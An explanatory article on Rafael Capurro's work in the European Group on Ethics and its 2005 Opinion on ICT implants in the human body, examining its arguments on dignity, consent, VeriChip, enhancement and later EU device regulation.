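# Rafael Capurro and the European Group on Ethics: The 2005 Opinion on ICT Implants in the Human Body

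## What was the European Group on Ethics, and what did Capurro do there?

Rafael Capurro is a philosopher of information ethics, the study of moral questions about how people produce, share and control information. He studied philosophy in Buenos Aires and Düsseldorf and, according to his web page *Rafael Capurro*, was professor of information science and information ethics in Stuttgart from 1986 to 2009. From 2001 until about 2010 he was a member of the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies ("the Group"), an independent body that advises the European Commission.

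On 16 March 2005 the Group adopted its Opinion No. 20 ("the Opinion") on ICT implants, which are devices placed in the body that use information and communication technology, such as heart pacemakers and identification chips. Capurro and the Italian jurist Stefano Rodotà were the rapporteurs, the members who prepare an Opinion and present it to the rest. The Opinion is non-binding advice. It is the work of twelve people, so a sentence in it is not by itself evidence of what Capurro believed.

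### The Group and its rules

The European Commission set up its first standing panel on ethics, the Group of Advisers on the Ethical Implications of Biotechnology, in November 1991. On 16 December 1997 it replaced that panel with the European Group on Ethics and extended the mandate to all areas of science and technology, according to the preamble to the Commission's *Commission Decision of 23 December 2009 on the renewal of the mandate* (2009). Microchips would have been an odd subject for a panel limited to biotechnology.

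*The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies* (Capurro, 2004) reprints in full the remit of March 2001, which applied during Capurro's first term. The Commission appointed twelve members for their expertise and personal qualities to four-year terms, renewable once. They could take up a question at the Commission's request or on their own initiative. The European Parliament and the Council could draw the Commission's attention to a question but could not commission an Opinion. Working meetings were closed to the public, but the Group could invite experts, order studies and hold public round tables. It had to publish every Opinion immediately after adopting it.

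If the members were not unanimous, the published text had to include the dissenting view. In 2002, for example, one member dissented from the Group's opinion on patents involving human stem cells, arguing that obtaining embryonic stem cells requires destroying an embryo.

In 2001 CORDIS, the Commission's research news service, reported in *A revitalised European Group on Ethics and new technologies eyes the future* that the Commission President selected the group's members informally. By 2005 there was an open call, which drew 38 applications. The group's make-up was also a political issue that year. Two conservative members of the European Parliament complained, in a statement quoted in CORDIS's *New members of European group on ethics in science and new technologies*, that most of the group's members up to then had supported "a relatively unlimited freedom of research". They had stem cells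 in mind. Their complaint fits the implant Opinion badly, since the Opinion would forbid several uses of the technology outright.

### Capurro's two terms

According to Capurro, the Commission chose the twelve members on 2 April 2001. The European Commission (2001) announced their names on 24 April, and the next day Agence Europe's *Commission nominates new European Ethics Group for a four-year mandate* (2001) listed him among seven newcomers. According to a European Commission press release (2001), the Group first met in Brussels on 29 May. It elected the French lawyer Noëlle Lenoir as president and the Swedish philosopher Göran Hermerén as her deputy at that meeting.

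That mandate expired in March 2005, the month of the implant Opinion, and the Commission appointed a new Group about seven months later. Nine of the outgoing members wished to stay. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 19 October 2005 on the appointment of the members* (2005) reappointed six of them, including Capurro, and added nine new members, but it did not appoint Rodotà.

Capurro's second term was due to end on 20 October 2009. A new Commission was about to take office, and the outgoing one wanted to let it choose the members. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 14 October 2009 on the extension of the mandate* (2009) therefore extended the existing appointments until a later decision replaced them. In late December the Commission renewed the mandate for five years but had not yet named the new members.

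This largely explains why Capurro's own pages give his membership as "2000-2010". The extension accounts for 2010. The 2000 seems to come from the name of the mandate rather than the date of his appointment, since the previous Group's term ran to the end of 2000 and *Ethically Speaking*, the newsletter of the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, refers to the "2000 – 2005 mandate". On his *Digital Library* page, the heading "Mandate 2000-2005" stands directly above a sentence that dates the appointments to 24 April 2001. The same page incorrectly gives 2015 as the year the Group finished its activities. The European Commission's *President Juncker and Commissioner Moedas Appoint New EGE to advise Commission* (2017) announced fifteen new members in March 2017, and EU Reporter (2022) covered the appointment of another fifteen.

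Before the new Group first met, Capurro (2001) told colleagues on the e-mail list Mistica that he and Spiros Simitis, a specialist in IT law, would represent information ethics in a body that had so far worked mainly on bioethics. He sent the message, *Grupo europeo de etica*, in Spanish on 5 May 2001. Simitis soon resigned, as did Lenoir, and the Commission filled the two places in September 2002 with a constitutional lawyer and a scholar of private law.

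After those changes, the Group had four lawyers, three biologists, two medical ethicists, a fertility doctor, a moral theologian and Capurro, according to the updated list of members in *The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies* (Capurro, 2002). One of the lawyers was Rodotà, whom Capurro had left out of his count in 2001. Rodotà was professor of civil law in Rome and chaired both the Italian Data Protection Authority and the European group of data protection authorities. He had also served on the previous Group. After Simitis left, Capurro and Rodotà were the two members whose work centred on information, which is probably why the implant Opinion fell to them.

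The Group issued ten Opinions over Capurro's two terms, and he was rapporteur for two of them, the one on implants and Opinion No. 25, on the ethics of synthetic biology (the design and construction of biological parts and organisms). His co-rapporteurs on No. 25 were the geneticist Pere Puigdomènech, Julian Kinderlerer and Paula Martinho da Silva. The Group adopted it during the extension, on 17 or 19 November 2009 (his pages give both dates). The President of the Commission had requested No. 25, whereas the Group wrote the Opinion on implants on its own initiative.

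### What he thought ethics committees were for

Capurro wrote about ethics committees while he sat on one. In a 2004 article, he wrote, "Their task is reflection, not decision-making or dogmatic proclamation". He argued that a committee is neither a legal nor a moral authority. In his view, it may look for consensus but does not need it, and its purpose is to encourage public ethical reflection, not to make policy "more moral". He acknowledged a weakness in such bodies, which is that they draw their legitimacy from whoever sets them up, sometimes a parliament and sometimes, as with the European Group on Ethics, an executive.

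Capurro sets out the philosophical grounds in *Ethics and Public Policy Within a Digital Environment* (2002), which the Group later reprinted in its general report. He starts from Aristotle, who held that a good citizen and a good person are not necessarily the same, and that written laws state only the general case and can be changed, cautiously, when citizens deliberate about them. Hobbes leaves no room for such criticism of the law, because his sovereign absorbs the moral life of the community. Kant restores criticism, but as something scholars do in print, free of censorship. Capurro places the ethics committee between government and society, where it examines moral assumptions that the law had taken for granted and that new science has unsettled, while parliament makes the decisions.

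Capurro therefore warned, in 2002 and again in 2010, that it would be a "moralistic fallacy" to see the committee's work as ethics controlling politics or society. In his view, ethics, policy and society should remain relatively independent of one another, because otherwise committees become a danger to responsible political decisions.

The Group may never have been as detached as that. Lenoir told CORDIS that it was "really part of the decision making process", although it had no formal power. In *Ethics and Public Policy in Europe*, Capurro (2010) acknowledged that non-binding Opinions can influence politics, particularly when Council decisions adopt them as reference documents. Views also differed on consensus. The two parliamentarians who welcomed the 2005 appointments did so partly because they thought a proposal that very different people agree on is likely to last. Capurro does not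 see a printed dissent as a failure, because it also helps the public think about the issue.

The implant Opinion is fairly consistent with his account. Its stated objective is "primarily to raise awareness and questions", and although it also calls for legislation, it leaves the decision to the legislator.

### How the Group made the Opinion

Puigdomènech wrote in the Group's newsletter that it chose the subject because electronic devices that people used to carry in their pockets were beginning to move into the body, and the Group felt it was time to consider the technical, legal and ethical issues. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies' *Ethical Aspects of ICT Implants in the Human Body* (2005) records in its opening pages that the Group heard experts and Commission officials in Brussels on 15 December 2003, 16 March 2004 and 15 June 2004, and held a round table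 in Amsterdam on 21 December 2004. Dr Fabienne Nsanze wrote a technical review of existing and planned implants, dated February 2005, which the Group annexed to its text. Between these dates the members worked as usual, in monthly meetings and by e-mail.

F. Hamburg attended the Amsterdam meeting for the commission of the European Union's Catholic bishops' conferences and described it in *Impressions on the "Ethical Aspects of ICT Implants in the Human Body"* (2005). A surgeon, an ethicist, a patients' representative and a physician who researched implants spoke about brain implants. The discussion focused on technical points, a general unease that extended to military use, fear of a surveillance society, and the patient's autonomy, including the question of who is in charge if someone can operate an implant by remote control.

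Hamburg came away dissatisfied. He thought the meeting had raised far more questions than it answered, and that speakers and audience were "strikingly mute" about the limits society may set on an individual's claims. This is one participant's impression, and he objected on theological grounds to how the others used the word "autonomy". But the Opinion supports his first point, since it contains a long list of questions that the Group left open. The Group said more about society's limits three months later than its guests had, holding that a person's consent is not always enough.

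The Group adopted the text on 16 March 2005. It ends with twelve names, including Hermerén's as chairperson, and records no dissent, which under the Group's rules means the vote was unanimous. Individual members might still have written some paragraphs differently, but the meetings were closed, so outsiders cannot know what bargaining, if any, took place.

### The implants the Group had in view

The Opinion covers devices inside the body. It leaves out implants in animals and, for the most part, wearable computers. Its technical chapter mostly lists devices by purpose and stage of development.

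Medical implants were the established part of the field. Pacemakers dated from the 1960s. Another example was the cochlear implant, which bypasses the damaged part of the ear and sends signals directly to the auditory nerve, whereas a hearing aid amplifies sound.

Identification implants were newer, and the Opinion refers repeatedly to one called VeriChip. It was about the size of a grain of rice and was placed in the fatty tissue below the triceps. It used radio-frequency identification (RFID), in which a scanner reads a number stored on a chip. Farmers and pet owners had used RFID tags on animals since the early 1980s. The makers of VeriChip offered it for access to medical records, proof of identity and secondary verification in financial transactions. Guests at the Baja Beach Club, which had branches in Spain and the Netherlands, used it to order and pay for drinks. A scanner had to be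 within a few feet to read the chip, so VeriChip could show that someone had passed a given point but could not be used to track that person around a city.

Other devices existed only in laboratories or company announcements. Researchers hoped to build an artificial hippocampus, a chip that would do the work of the damaged brain region that forms memories. VeriChip's maker, Applied Digital Solutions, said in May 2003 that it had successfully tested Digital Angel, an implantable satellite tracker more than six centimetres across, but technical experts questioned whether the device could work.

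The glossary also classifies implants by how they operate, whatever their purpose. A passive implant, such as the Group's example, VeriChip, relies on an external electromagnetic field. An online implant needs a connection to an outside computer, or can be read by one. Biosensors, for instance, could measure blood pressure or glucose inside the body and alert a doctor. An offline implant, such as a deep brain stimulator that controls the tremor of Parkinson's disease, works independently once set up.

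These labels can overlap, because "passive" describes where the power comes from and "online" describes who can access the device. VeriChip is passive, but it is arguably also online, since a scanner reads it from outside. The Group cared more about the connection than the power supply. It regarded a pacemaker as unproblematic at first sight, and saw the risk of misuse chiefly in implants that others can access through a digital network.

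## Why did the Opinion hold that consent is not enough?

In 2005, European law had rules for medical devices and personal data, but none specifically for ICT implants. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies therefore worked from general principles, which it drew from the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, the Council of Europe's convention on biomedicine, the EU's data protection directives and several national codes. It gave the Charter particular weight, although the Charter did not become legally binding until 2009. The legal chapter (Section 4) sets out eight principles and ends with their implications for implants.

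| Principle | What it requires | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Human dignity | Public authorities must respect and protect the worth of every person. | Turning the body into an object that others control remotely, or into a mere source of information |
| Integrity of the person | Everyone has a right to respect for their body and mind. | Treating consent as sufficient for every kind of implant |
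| Data protection | People keep control of information about themselves. | No particular device, but every implant needs a prior check of its effect on privacy |
| Precaution | Serious but uncertain risks justify protective measures in proportion to the possible harm. | No particular device, but regulators must distinguish active from passive, reversible from irreversible and online from offline implants |
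| Purpose specification | The aim must be definite and must fit the values at stake. | Judging medical and non-medical uses alike, or using a medical purpose to make other uses respectable |
| Data minimisation | An intrusive tool is lawful only if a less intrusive one cannot do the job. | Chips that only identify patients, where a less invasive and equally secure tool exists |
| Proportionality | Even a legitimate purpose does not justify excessive means. | Implants that serve only to ease entry to public premises |
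| Relevance | The technology must bear closely on the circumstances. | Nothing separate |

The Group applied "data minimisation" to intrusion into the body. The name is slightly misleading, because in data protection law the principle normally limits how much information an organisation may collect. Under the Group's version, the individual must also have a condition that no other tool can deal with.

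### Consent as one condition among several

The Group held that consent "is necessary, but is not sufficient" to make an implant legitimate. Nobody may implant a device in someone against their wishes or without their knowledge, and people may refuse an implant, or have one removed if that is technically possible. But an implant is not lawful simply because an informed adult agreed to it.

The reasoning is in the ethical chapter (Section 5), which treats dignity and integrity as fundamental and derives from them informed consent, privacy, non-discrimination, equity and the rule against using people merely as a means. On this view, consent matters because the person who gives it has dignity, so it cannot authorise a violation of dignity. The argument is coherent, but it cannot settle any case until someone explains which acts violate dignity and how a person's choice about their own body could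 be one of them.

A second argument in the legal chapter avoids that difficulty because it does not depend on whether the choice to have an implant is wise. Autonomy includes freedom from outside control, and whoever runs the electronic link to an implant may be able to locate the wearer or alter the stored data without the wearer's knowledge. Common technical standards would let strangers do the same. Consent to an implant does not cover whatever a third party later writes on it. The argument applies best to implants that others can reprogram and less well to VeriChip, which holds only a fixed number, though the records linked to that number can change.

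### The Omega judgment

The Group's first legal authority was a case about a laser-tag game. Omega, a German company, opened a "laserdrome" in Bonn in 1994, where players fired laser guns at sensor tags, including tags on other players' jackets. The city's police authority banned the version with human targets and set a fine of 10,000 marks for each game. Omega objected that the ban interfered with the supply of services by its British partner, and Germany's Federal Administrative Court asked the European Court of Justice whether Community law allowed the ban. In its *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-36/02* (2004), the European court announced that it did, because an affront to human dignity can justify restricting the freedom to provide services.

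The Group concluded that dignity is an "absolute boundary", and that the players' informed consent could not make the game acceptable. The full judgment, which Trüe reprints in *Introduction to EU Law*, only partly supports this. The European Court did not discuss the players' consent. The German court said dignity "cannot be waived in the context of an entertainment", but it was interpreting the German constitution. The European Court also did not treat dignity as absolute, since it checked that the ban went no further than necessary and noted that the ban covered only the version with human targets. It also held that member states need not share one conception of how to protect dignity, and the same game was lawfully on sale in the United Kingdom.

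By analogy with *Omega*, a country could ban nightclub chips without breaching Community law. But the ruling would not require any country to ban them, so it is weak support for the view that such chips are already unlawful across Europe.

The game also differs from the implant in how it involves other people. The German court found that the players were not degrading their opponents, but objected that the game encouraged an attitude that denies other people's right to respect. A person who has a chip put in their own arm isn't shooting at anyone, so the court's reasoning would apply only if implants were shown to change how people regard each other. The Group had something like this in mind, since its ethical chapter describes a gradual shift from observing people, through cameras and biometrics, to modifying them into "networked individuals". Such a shift would harm society, and a legislature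 could reasonably act on it, but the Group gave little evidence that it was happening.

### Profit from the body, and sensitive data

The second support is the ban on making the human body a source of profit, which appears in the Charter, the biomedicine convention and a UNESCO declaration. The Group suggested that an "extensive construction" of this ban might forbid implants for broadly commercial ends, such as getting into a disco on preferential terms. It was right to be tentative, because the ban is aimed chiefly at trade in organs and tissue. A customer who gets a chip implanted to enter a club sells no part of their body, and at most the club profits from the device.

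The third support is stronger because it is an existing rule under which consent can be insufficient. The 1995 Data Protection Directive allowed member states to rule that a person's explicit consent was not enough for others to use sensitive data, such as data on health, sex life or opinions. Italy, for example, also required authorisation from its supervisory authority. The Group inferred that people are not free to do whatever they like with their "electronic body", and by extension with their physical one. But the rule was optional, and it directly limited only what others could do with a person's data, not what people could do to themselves.

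The stricter rule may still apply to VeriChip. Roosendaal and Kosta (2008), in *A Study on ICT Implants*, written for an EU-funded research network on identity, explain that a bare number counts as personal data if someone can link it to an individual through a database. They also count information about alcohol consumption as health data. A nightclub's record of what each chipped customer drank could therefore fall under the rule.

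### Two chips, one set of tests

The Baja Beach Club in Barcelona is the easiest case for seeing how the tests work together. A trained employee injected the chip at the club, and customers used it to enter the VIP areas and pay for drinks.

The Group's method starts with the purpose. Faster entry and payment is a lawful aim, but not a medical one. The Baja chip then fails the test of necessity, because a card or wristband could do the same job and the customer has no personal condition that calls for an implant. Its relevance is doubtful, since it stays in the arm when the customer goes home. On proportionality, the last test, the Group had already rejected implants used "exclusively to facilitate entrance to public premises". The chip also handled payment, so it does not quite match that description, but the added convenience hardly makes the means less excessive. The customer's consent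 does not change the result, because consent cannot make up for failing the other tests.

Roosendaal and Kosta reach a different conclusion about the same club. They doubt that skipping a queue is worth a chip, but leave the choice to the individual as long as the chip is not compulsory. The Group's best reply comes from their own list of what a club could infer from the scans: how often and at what hours a customer comes, how much they drink, whether they may have a drinking problem, and whether they bring friends who spend money. A customer who accepted the chip to get drinks faster might well not have thought of these uses. Roosendaal and Kosta call them speculation, and had no evidence that the club did any of this.

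A chip that identifies a patient passes the first test, because its purpose is medical. The remaining question is whether a less invasive and equally secure tool exists. A bracelet or card may be enough for an alert patient, but an implant has an advantage for someone who is often unconscious or confused, because the patient cannot lose it. Roosendaal and Kosta mention a policeman who crashed during a pursuit in 2006 and whose doctors found his records through his VeriChip, reportedly the first time the device had saved a life. They also note that researchers had cloned the chip, which weakens any claim that it is more secure.

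An awkward result of the minimisation test is that an informed adult who prefers a chip to a bracelet cannot have the chip if the bracelet works as well. The Group required a justification for the implant even when it intrudes only on the person who receives it.

### The American list of risks

On 12 October 2004, two days before the *Omega* judgment, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued an order on VeriChip. The Group reproduced the agency's list of ten risks, including tissue reactions, migration of the chip, compromised information security, electrical hazards, incompatibility with magnetic resonance imaging and needle injuries. It expressed surprise that the FDA had authorised tests despite these risks, and added that authorisation "might have been denied" if the precautionary principle had guided the decision on the most uncertain ones. According to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Implantable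 RFID chip decision draws criticism* (2004), the US privacy group CASPIAN had already cited the list to dispute the agency's assurance that the device was safe.

The remark is one of the weaker passages in the Opinion. Roosendaal and Kosta describe the FDA's decision as approval to market the system as a medical device, not merely authorisation of tests. In its *Classification of Implantable Radiofrequency Transponder System for Patient Identification and Health Information*, the FDA judged that special controls would give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. Its guidance, *Implantable Radiofrequency Transponder System for Patient Identification and Health Information*, pairs the risks with countermeasures, such as tests of whether the chip moves and checks on sterility and biocompatibility. Such a list sets out what manufacturers have to control and is not in itself a case for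 refusal. The Group's own account of precaution is also fairly close to the American procedure, because the Group rejects "zero risk" as a goal and asks for measures in proportion to the possible harm.

The Group had a point about long-term effects, on which it said no reliable studies existed. By 2008 the press had reported a possible cancer risk from RFID implants that was not on the FDA's list of risks. The precautionary principle is meant for this kind of uncertainty, but it would support further research or a delay more clearly than a permanent ban.

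### Whose idea of dignity?

Much of the argument rests on dignity, a word the Group admitted is ambiguous. People use it both to demand respect for an individual's autonomy and to control individuals for the sake of values others want to impose. The Group did not give a rule for telling a proper appeal to dignity from an improper one.

The definition of dignity that the Opinion quotes does not explain why consent is not enough. William Cheshire, writing in the journal *Ethics & Medicine* in 2002, called dignity an "exalted moral status" that belongs to every being of human origin, whatever its capacities. Phrases such as "human substance" rest on a metaphysics that many Europeans do not share, and "every being of human origin" implies a position on embryos, a subject on which the Group itself had divided in 2002. Even if a reader accepts all this, the definition is little help with implants.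 If dignity does not depend on capacities, a chip cannot reduce it. The duties towards people that Cheshire lists concern the treatment of *other* human beings, so they could bind a club that injects its customers with chips, but they do not cover what a customer may choose.

The bioethicist Ruth Macklin called dignity "a useless concept in medical ethics," arguing that it merely stands in for principles such as autonomy and respect for persons. A contributor to the President's Council on Bioethics' *Human Dignity and Bioethics* quotes her but disagrees, regarding dignity as a distinct ideal.

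*The Dignity of Human Life* offers the best defence of the Group's position. It argues that an indignity remains one even if the person consented to it in advance, and gives the examples of people who volunteer their living but unconscious bodies for surrogacy or amputation training. Many readers will find these examples persuasive, which shows that consent does not always answer the objection. But the examples are extreme, and extending the argument to a rice-sized chip requires first showing that the chip is an indignity. The Group said much more about why remote control and surveillance might be indignities than about why ordinary identification would be.

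### Consent under pressure

Roosendaal and Kosta's 2008 study, which responds to the Group in detail, later grew into a book, Gasson, Kosta and Bowman's *Human ICT Implants* (2012). Mireille Hildebrandt and Bernhard Anrig wrote the book's chapter on ethics, and Arnold Roosendaal wrote the one on bodily integrity. The 2008 study also has chapters or sections on both subjects.

The study finds that the Opinion's treatment of ethics leaves "many issues outside of the discussion", including the pressure under which people consent. If insurers will pay only for patients who carry a monitoring implant, consent becomes "a farce". Once an enhancement becomes normal, those who refuse it fall behind. A heart patient may have to accept a pacemaker with a wireless link because manufacturers no longer make any other kind. Employers can exert similar pressure. In 2004, for example, more than a hundred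 staff in the Mexican Attorney-General's organised-crime division received chips that opened restricted areas.

These examples support the Group's conclusion better than *Omega* does. They show how consent can be informed without being free, and they don't depend on whether a free choice offends against dignity. They justify less, though, because pressure is a reason to protect employees and patients but not obviously a reason to stop a nightclub customer from getting an implant when there are other ways to pay.

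The study also argues that data minimisation cannot protect people from group profiling, because a company can build a profile from other people's data and then match an individual to it with very little information. It recommends instead that people with implants have access to the logic behind decisions about them. This is a fair criticism of ordinary data minimisation. It only partly applies to the Group, whose version of the principle was about intrusion into the body, and who separately asked for transparency about who controls the network an implant connects to.

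### Where the body ends

Roosendaal and Kosta ask whether a voluntary implant infringes the right to bodily integrity at all. They start from the Dutch constitution, whose article on the body covers both protection from others and freedom to decide for oneself. On one view, an unneeded operation violates integrity, but consent "repairs" the violation. On another, the implant becomes part of the body, so the right protects it too. The researcher Kevin Warwick reported that he soon regarded his experimental implant as part of himself. Roosendaal and Kosta warn that the right may lose its value if people no longer agree on what a body is.

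The Group first reads Article 3 of the Charter as forbidding anything that may jeopardise integrity, even with consent. It then concedes that the law does not treat integrity as absolute, and suggests that the principle may not apply where an implant restores or even enhances a function. On that basis, it is hard to condemn a small chip that causes no lasting loss of function. Later writers have tended to tie the right more closely to consent. In *Neurointerventions in criminal justice*, for example, Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2023) discuss the worry that brain interventions might infringe offenders' bodily integrity when the state imposes them *without* valid consent. The legal scholar Bublitz reports that some colleagues would redefine the right or even abandon it because its foundations are so uncertain.

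Roosendaal and Kosta also doubt that secretly reading an implanted chip differs much from secretly reading a passport. They suggest the only difference may be that a person can leave the passport at home. That difference matters a great deal to the Group's argument, because someone who carries a card can withdraw consent on any day by leaving it at home, while someone with an implant needs a minor operation. This is probably the most convincing link between bodily integrity and the limits of consent, and it explains why the Group wanted regulators to distinguish reversible from irreversible implants.

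### Many inadmissible, none dangerous in itself?

The legal chapter ends with the statement that its principles "might lead one to conclude" that many actual or potential implants are "legally inadmissible". In its milder recommendations (Section 6), the Group stated that implants are not in themselves a danger to freedom or dignity, and that the right to privacy includes "the right to have an ICT implant".

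The two positions are logically compatible because the milder one is about devices and the severe one is about their uses. The Group had said that minimisation, proportionality and the related tests concern the context of use. The severe sentence also includes the phrase "given the current circumstances", so a use that fails today might pass once better evidence or safeguards exist.

The legal chapter and the recommendations differ on who has to justify what. The legal chapter calls many implants inadmissible. It allows for exceptions but refers only to the passage on surveillance, where a legislature would have to authorise the use, so someone who wants a harmless chip for convenience has no exception to rely on. The recommendations seem to start from a right to the implant, but only if it complies with the Opinion's principles, which include the tests that the convenience chip fails. In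 practice, the right mostly means that people with a lawful implant need not declare it.

The Opinion's legal chapter gives the example of an implant used to enter a nightclub and refers the reader to the recommendations on non-medical implants. There the Group asks for informed consent, proportionality and safety checks before sale, but does not mention the nightclub. A legislator who read only the recommendations would not learn that the Group considers an implant disproportionate if its only purpose is to get someone through the door.

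## Which implants did the Opinion accept, restrict or reject, and what came of its advice?

In its recommendations, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies sorted implants by purpose. It accepted medical implants on certain conditions and was wary of nearly all others.

| Use | Position | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Accepted | The objective is important (saving lives, restoring health or improving quality of life), the implant is necessary, and there is no less invasive and more cost-effective method |
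| Research | Accepted with limits | Volunteers consent after learning of long-term risks and have a practical way to leave the study |
| Non-medical uses in general | Restricted | Informed consent, proportionality, data protection and safety checks before sale |
| Enhancement | Mostly rejected | Only to bring people into the "normal" range or improve their health prospects |
| Surveillance | Permitted but not favoured | A specific law, urgent necessity in a democratic society, no less intrusive method, and a court that approves and monitors each case |
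| Military | Same general principles as surveillance | As above |
| Remote control of a person's will | Rejected | None |

Read literally, the last condition for health implants excludes an implant only if the alternative is both less invasive and more cost-effective, so an expensive bracelet would not rule out a cheaper implanted chip. The minimisation test in the legal chapter does not mention cost. The Group also wanted access to medical implants to depend on need, not on wealth or social position.

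The Opinion was stricter about implants that surgeons cannot remove without risking severe damage or death. It allowed researchers to use these only in studies that aim for a clear therapeutic benefit to the participant. It allowed implants in children and in adults without legal capacity only under the Council of Europe's biomedicine convention, which broadly requires a direct benefit to the person and a representative's permission.

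The Group thought that lawful implants should be undeclared and unrecognisable to others. That protects the wearer's privacy but overlooks bystanders. *Transhumanism* (Warwick, 2016) describes Rob Spence, who lost an eye in an accident at 13 and now has a video camera in his false eye. The camera does not restore his sight, but it sends live pictures to a remote display. The people he looks at might reasonably want to know about the camera.

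On enhancement, the Group called for bans on four uses of implants: as a basis for "cyber-racism", to change identity, memory or perception of oneself and others, to dominate others, and to coerce people who have no such device. It did not define cyber-racism, although in its ethical chapter it asked whether creating an improved "race" through implants would be a new form of racism. The ban on domination would be hard to enforce, because regulators approve devices and cannot easily check users' motives.

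The surveillance rule is also stricter in practice than it appears. The Group thought tracking might be justified for prisoners on early release or for vulnerable children. But an ankle tag can already locate a prisoner, so an implant would usually fail the requirement that no less intrusive method exists. The Group gave military use one sentence and did not explain how a court would supervise implants in soldiers or how freely a soldier under orders could consent.

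### An implant that treats depression

The Group wrote that ICT devices should not be used "to manipulate mental functions or change personal identity". Yet its technical chapter lists vagus nerve stimulation, in which an implant sends electrical pulses to a nerve in the neck, as a treatment for severe depression. That treatment is meant to change the patient's mood, and an artificial hippocampus would change a patient's memory.

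These passages are best reconciled by noting that the prohibition appears in the recommendations on non-medical purposes, so a doctor treating depression would follow the health rules instead. The ethical chapter supports this reading, since it lists implants that change "psychic functions" among those that need special caution, not among those to forbid. But the Group based the prohibition on the right to mental integrity, which patients have too, and did not explain why a medical purpose makes a difference.

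The answer may be that treatment restores a patient's control over their own mind. This argument is stronger for severe depression than for a healthy person who would like to be more cheerful. It also depends on keeping medical and non-medical uses separate, but Gasson and colleagues expect medical implants to gradually be adopted for non-medical use. They describe early experiments in which stimulating the brain's "pleasure centres" radically changed mood and personality. About 70 patients received permanent stimulators in that period, but the procedure fell into disrepute because doctors used it indiscriminately and it often failed.

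In *Cyborg Mind* (2019), MacKellar quotes a question from a European Parliament report about what to think of the self if mood and emotions "can be manipulated at will". Much depends on who controls the manipulation. A patient who can turn a stimulator down is in a different position from one whose settings only a clinic can change, but the Group's prohibition does not distinguish between them.

### Deaf children and the "normal" range

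The Opinion acknowledges in a footnote that "normal" is not a precise concept. It describes the normal condition as one that generally prevails, does not result from genetic malfunction, disease or deficiency, and has no observable abnormalities. This combines a statistical test with a medical one, and the two can give different results. Failing memory is common among very old people, so it may be normal on the first test but a deficiency on the second. An unusually poor memory in a healthy person may be abnormal on the first test but normal on the second.

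Most people would consider bringing someone up to the normal range treatment rather than enhancement. By that definition, the only enhancement the Group's rule allowed was for health, and its example was an immune system made resistant to HIV.

The Group itself questioned the standard when it discussed cochlear implants for deaf children. It wrote that efforts to promote the implants favour "a particular view of 'normality'" and pay too little attention to psychological, linguistic and social questions, including the effect on the signing community. Many deaf people who sign do not consider themselves deficient. The Group asked for further study of the risks and benefits, fair access, and the difference between implants in one ear and both.

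The enhancement rule is little help here because it requires the person to want the implant and consent to it, which a small child cannot do. Parents have to decide, and if they wait until the child is old enough to choose, the child will have passed the early years, when spoken language is easiest to learn. The implant also doesn't reliably bring hearing into the normal range. In 2012 Gasson and colleagues reported that about 20% of users could communicate without lip-reading, although the vast majority could communicate fluently with it. A child might therefore need sign language as well, so the Group's concern about the signing community is a practical one.

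### Kevin Warwick's case for enhancement

Warwick, a British engineer, has tried enhancement on himself. In August 1998 he had an RFID chip implanted in his left arm. The chip opened doors and switched on lights as he moved around his department. Later a surgeon spent two hours implanting an array of 100 electrodes in the median nerve of his arm. He used the array to receive signals from an ultrasonic sensor, drive a wheelchair and control a robot hand in England from New York. Stimulation of the nerve let him feel the force of the hand's grip. His wife took part in an experiment that sent simple signals directly between their nervous systems.

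Warwick argues that the human body is limited, since speech is a slow and imprecise way to send a complex signal from one brain to another. A direct link to a computer, in his view, could offer faster communication and new senses. He adds that the same experiment can serve both therapy and enhancement. Ultrasonic sensing might help a blind person find their way, but Warwick was healthy and wanted to see whether it would work. If the device is the same and the risk is similar, the Group needs a reason to allow it for one user and refuse it to the other.

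The Group objected to enhancement mainly because it feared a two-class society and a wider gap between rich and poor countries. Those are good reasons to subsidise or regulate enhancement, but they do not obviously justify refusing it to everyone, since societies tolerate many other advantages that money can buy.

Warwick's own doubts give the Group some support. He accepts that connecting a person's nervous system to a network lets others compromise that person's autonomy. He also raises the prospect of the two-class society the Group had in mind, asking whether enhanced people might come to regard ordinary humans much as humans now regard cows. He is happy with enhancement as long as he is among the enhanced, but concedes that those who prefer to stay human may not be happy with it.

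The Scottish Council on Human Bioethics later tried to combine the two positions. Its guidelines, in MacKellar's *Scottish Council on Human Bioethics Recommendations on Cyberneuroethics*, an appendix to *Cyborg Mind*, cite the Opinion in their notes as a source for several rules, including those on domination and data privacy and the rule that consent alone is not enough. The Opinion clearly influenced the Council, but the Council disagreed with it on enhancement. The guidelines protect people's freedom to enhance their bodies and brains and to improve their moods, and they narrow the ban on changing identity to changes made *without consent*.

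### The press in March 2005

Reporters worked largely from an official memo of 17 March that presented the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and its Opinion. The memo was milder than the Opinion and left out the four banned uses, the rule on mental functions, and the conclusion that many implants might be legally inadmissible.

CORDIS put the warning about non-medical implants in its headline, *ICT implants a potential threat to human dignity, says ethics group*. Agence Europe's *European Group on Ethics calls for caution in electronic implants* (2005) stressed that medical use could be justified with the patient's clear consent. The digital rights group EDRi (2005) reported the data protection argument but wrongly counted wearable devices as implants. Bioethics Today's *Information Under the Skin* reproduced long passages of the memo.

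The Register's *EU fusses over cyberhumans* (2005) was the most entertaining of these reports and the least reliable. It called Warwick "Captain Cyborg" and said the enhancement rule "sounds the death knell" for his plans. The Opinion was advisory, so it could not stop him, and the Group had accepted research on healthy volunteers who give informed consent. The article also omitted the memo's exception for improving health prospects.

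### Did Europe regulate implants like drugs?

The Group asked that medical implants face the same regulation as drugs "when the medical goal is the same". On this view, a nerve stimulator for depression should have to pass tests comparable to those for an antidepressant.

European law has moved closer to what the Opinion advised. Regulation (EU) 2017/745 on medical devices replaced the 1990 directive on active implants and has applied since May 2021. It places active implants in the highest risk class, normally requires manufacturers to run clinical investigations before sale, and subjects those investigations to ethical review. But drugs and implants are still regulated separately. Public authorities authorise drugs, while implants are certified by "notified bodies", organisations that member states designate and manufacturers pay.

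The Opinion probably did not cause this change. The Regulation's preamble does not cite it, and much of the political pressure came from the scandal over a French company that had filled breast implants with industrial silicone. The Group had identified a weakness in the law, but the law might well have developed in the same way without the Opinion.

### The missing law on non-medical implants

The Group also asked the European Commission to propose legislation on non-medical implants. The EU did not pass a specific law on them in response, and its general laws cover the subject only in part.

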